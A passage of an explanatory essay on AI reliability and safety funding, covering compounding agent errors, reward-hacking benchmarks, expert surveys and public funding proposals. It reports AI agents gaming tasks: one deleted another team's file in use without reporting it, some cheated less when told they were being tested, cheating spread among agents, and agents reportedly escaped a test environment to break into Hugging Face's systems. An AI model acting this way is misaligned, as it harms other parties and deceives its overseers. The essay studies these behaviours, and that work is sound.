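Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that capable enough models will be reliable anyway. They agree that this holds for a model with 100% accuracy, but reply that today's models are far from perfect and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This reply is weaker for jobs that do not get harder over time. For example, models may become nearly perfect at handling an airline's refund requests while still failing the latest benchmark.

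### Small errors in long tasks

An agent that is nearly perfect at each step may still be inadequate for a task with many steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The table shows how this chance depends on the length of the task.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
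| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's per-step error rate tenfold lets it attempt tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Much of what people call capability, such as finishing a day's work unattended, therefore depends on reliability at each step.

The calculation assumes that a single error ruins the task, but in practice agents can notice and repair mistakes. If the agent in the first row repaired nine out of ten mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%.

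It also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that 1% of tasks confuse the agent at every step and the others never do. Its success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of its tasks. Errors that occur together do more damage when agents check one another's work. Three independent reviewers that each miss 1% of faults will all miss a given fault one time in a million. If they share a blind spot, this could happen one time in a hundred.

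### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass every check on a task while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published results for 20 models, based on 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

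The figures below for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
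| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, and both rarely cheated. This is evidence against a general lag of reliability behind capability. It suggests that developers can reduce cheating when they try, and that some have tried harder or more successfully than others.

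If ordinary work offered as many chances to cheat as Gray Swan's scenarios, even an agent with a 0.8% cheating rate would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent runs. Rates in real use may also be higher, since Fable 5.2 cheated much less in the earlier experiment when given a note that the task was part of a benchmark.

Cheating by AI models is hard to count. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to read everything a model did in its tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes them, so it doesn't rely on a judge.

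Cheating can also spread between agents, which undermines any calculation that treats their failures as independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it cheated anyway. On a new problem, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

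### What the spending figures show

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, states that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. It also says that AI investment in 2026 is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which would mean at least several hundred billion dollars.

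Public commitments to safe-by-design AI are much smaller. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced the largest one discussed here, a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to its work. That is several times LawZero's initial funding and more than twice the £59 million budget of Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, but less than Bengio's estimate of the cost of a single full-scale model.

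A ratio of these figures would be dramatic but not meaningful. The investment total covers one year and includes data centres, which are not research. Companies use them to answer customers' questions as well as to train models, and safety researchers run experiments on the same chips. The commitment to LawZero is a maximum, which the government may pay over several years.

The definitions of safety work and total spending matter just as much. A company might spend $20 billion in a year, with $16 billion going to data centres and $4 billion to research. Suppose its safety team costs $100 million, and other researchers spend $400 million on making its agents less error-prone, mainly because customers complain. A critic could say that the company spends one dollar in 200 on safety. As a share of research spending alone, the figure is one dollar in 40, or one in eight if the work on errors also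 counts as safety.

Some of LawZero's own funding could reasonably count as spending on capability. It is for developing a new form of advanced AI, Scientist AI, which Bengio thinks could turn out to be more capable than ordinary models.

Spending inside companies is the hardest to see. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained recent models for better calibration and safety, since those measures improved while consistency did not, but they cannot confirm this because the training methods are secret. Princeton University and two philanthropic funders, Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving, supported their study, and OpenAI and Google provided computing credits.

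It is safe to conclude that capability receives far more money than reliability, but these figures do not support any particular ratio. Even a lopsided ratio would not prove that reliability is underfunded. An aircraft manufacturer spends much more on building aircraft than on analysing their brakes, which may be sensible. To judge whether reliability is underfunded, a funder needs to know what additional money would achieve.

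### Why companies might spend too little

Suppose a company could spend $10 million on a method that stops AI agents from damaging other people's computer systems. The method would prevent $50 million of damage, but most of the victims are not the company's customers, and competitors could copy the method once it became known. If the company gains only $5 million, it will not pay for the method even though society would gain five times the cost, a result economists would call a market failure.

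In July 2026, a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI harmed another company. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from the controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers. A court or an angry public can make a developer bear some of the consequences of such an incident, but this is much less likely when several companies' agents cause the harm together and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

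Competition adds to the problem because a company that delays a product to make it safer may lose customers to a rival that doesn't delay. In a study that MIT Sloan describes, experts named competitive pressures as one of the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harms over the next five years.

Formal guarantees also tend to pay off late. A company that requires a 15% annual return would pay at most about $12 million today for a benefit of $50 million in ten years. With competitors releasing new models every few weeks, managers may not look ten years ahead at all.

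In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) identifies three areas that companies are likely to neglect. Explaining why models develop unexpected abilities requires costly basic research with little immediate commercial return. Protecting AI infrastructure against hostile governments takes years, and companies may fail to coordinate. No one is clearly responsible for failures that arise when many agents interact.

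### Customers who pay for reliability

According to the same memo, companies do fix failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that give customers bad answers. There is plenty of demand for reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Casper and Mindermann write that doubts about reliability and security are holding back adoption of agents, so any developer who removed those doubts could sell more.

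Companies appear to respond. Casper and Mindermann report that frontier models now make fewer false statements and that developers have made their safeguards much harder, though not impossible, to get around. The low cheating rates of some models are further evidence. It is therefore doubtful that the market underfunds research on the everyday errors that users notice.

The market works less well for failures that are too rare for customers to notice, which matters most when a single failure could be a disaster. By the 3/*n* rule, a customer who runs 1,000 tasks without a failure can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 333. Most customers could not tell from experience whether a product fails once in 10,000 tasks or once in a million, so they have little reason to pay more for the lower rate.

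Reliability work can also make AI more capable, because an agent that makes fewer errors at each step can take on longer tasks. Rabanser and colleagues present this as an advantage and expect their measurements to speed up model development. The capability gain gives companies a reason to pay for such work themselves. But anyone who wants public money to help safety catch up with capability should be wary of funding reliability work, because some of the money would advance both. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share.

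### What experts would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers where more money would do the most good. The survey, for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, listed 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. Of the 515 people invited, 53 answered, between December 2024 and March 2025. They rated only the areas they knew, on two scales from 1 to 5:

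- Importance: whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- Tractability: whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The researchers multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas that received enough ratings. Six of the top ten concern better ways of evaluating AI systems. The areas closest to formal guarantees ranked much lower, as the table shows. The table also includes monitoring of agents for comparison.

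| Area | Importance | Tractability | People who rated it | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 4 | 35 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 | 45 |
| Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 | 51 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 | 54 |
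| Robustness to small changes in the input | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 | 65 |
| Control theory applied to AI safety | 3.09 | 2.60 | 10–11 | 72 |

A score of 3 means "neutral", so the 11 people who rated formal verification leaned towards calling it important, but were on average neutral about whether $10 million would achieve much.

These ranks are very uncertain. The experts disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other area. That area would rank about 18th if both its averages were one standard error higher (a typical amount of sampling error for a group of this size), and about 64th if both were one standard error lower. Different people also rated different areas, and one group may have been more generous than another. Some of the top positions rest on only three or four ratings.

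The two-year limit also counts against slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. They list eight areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability, and suggest larger, multi-year programmes for them. Those areas are in applied security and in understanding how models work internally. The experts did not rate formal verification as important enough for it to be on the list, so a longer deadline alone would not make it a priority for them.

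A survey today might get a different answer, because with AI it now takes much less work to prove ordinary software correct than it did then. Proofs about large neural networks have improved much less.

Casper and Mindermann also write that current formal methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave, though further work may lead to practical techniques. This judgement carries extra weight because Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, three of the best-known advocates of guaranteed safe AI, sat on the document's steering committee.

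### Proposals for public money

Casper and Mindermann call for faster growth in both public and private funding, and recommend that competitors share the cost of research that gives none of them much advantage. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about safety. Common standards for managing risk and ways to verify that companies keep their promises would fit this model. The argument implies that companies have little reason to pay for research that brings no competitive advantage, but also little reason to keep the results secret.

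In a memo, Kraprayoon proposes a research consortium led by two US agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Companies would contribute computing power and access to their models. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face when they deploy AI, and the companies could use the results commercially. Kraprayoon also suggests prizes, quick grants, and advance commitments to buy a technology once it works. A fellowship for young researchers, including the grants they would manage, would cost about $40 million a year. Agencies could start smaller by redirecting 5–10% of their existing AI research budgets.

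The memo's priorities are understanding unexpected model behaviour, securing hardware and infrastructure, and preparing for large numbers of agents. It does not single out formal guarantees for AI systems. Kraprayoon also worked on the IAPS survey, so the two documents are not independent evidence of what experts think.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a ranking by the security company Irregular, lists shared basics, such as common assessment methods and incident response plans, as the most cost-effective projects. Many of the most important projects are among the hardest to carry out and need governments or several companies to work together. O'Brien and colleagues found a similar split between what is important and what a small grant can achieve.

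### Is money the main constraint?

O'Brien and colleagues name three obstacles to progress: too little money, too few researchers with the right skills, and uncertainty about which research is worth doing. If skilled researchers are scarcer than money, a sudden increase in funding may mostly raise their salaries or move them between projects. Fellowships can help, but a new doctoral student needs years of training. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, the summary page for the same study, recommends training programmes and cheaper access to commercial models for researchers who cannot afford it. It also suggests using AI to speed up reliability research, which could ease the shortage sooner.

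A lack of ideas seems to be less of a problem, at least for reliability in general. Of the 53 experts, 52 gave at least one area a score of 4 or more on both scales. This is weak evidence, because the survey invited researchers who had published in these areas, and people tend to think well of their own field. It does show that the experts believe they could put the money to use.

Sometimes developers lack the will to use methods that already exist. Casper and Mindermann say that many recent AI incidents were preventable with established methods such as testing, fine-tuning and monitoring. More research would not have stopped those incidents. Casper and Mindermann call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the best available practices. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from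 a trial to real work. This would cost little compared with a research programme.

### The narrower case for formal guarantees

Formal guarantees are most valuable for severe failures that are too rare to show up in tests or in customers' experience, because market incentives to prevent them are weakest. If buyers can check a certificate, a supplier can charge for safety that they would otherwise have to take on trust. This works only if the guarantee covers the failure the buyer is worried about. For example, a proof that a classifier tolerates tiny changes to a photograph doesn't show that an agent won't delete files.

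The kind of work funded also matters. AI companies have made proofs much cheaper to produce as a side effect of their spending on capability, so some of what critics count as capability spending also helps formal methods. Public money spent on another AI system to find proofs may therefore duplicate what companies will soon sell. ARIA moved £18 million away from training a specialist AI for similar reasons.

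Commercial development is less likely to produce good specifications, audited models of power grids or hospitals, and small independent programs that check other tools' results. Many organisations could use these once they existed, but it would be difficult to charge each of them, so markets tend to neglect this kind of work. It would remain useful even if nobody ever proved anything important about a frontier language model.

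The case for funding Scientist AI is different, because it is a gamble on a design that has so far been argued only on paper. A government can reasonably take that gamble when the possible benefit is large and private investors are unwilling. It would still make sense to fund the cheap experiments before the expensive model. A small Predictor trained from scratch could show whether the network learns to separate what is true from what people say, and if it failed, most of the C$300 million could be saved.
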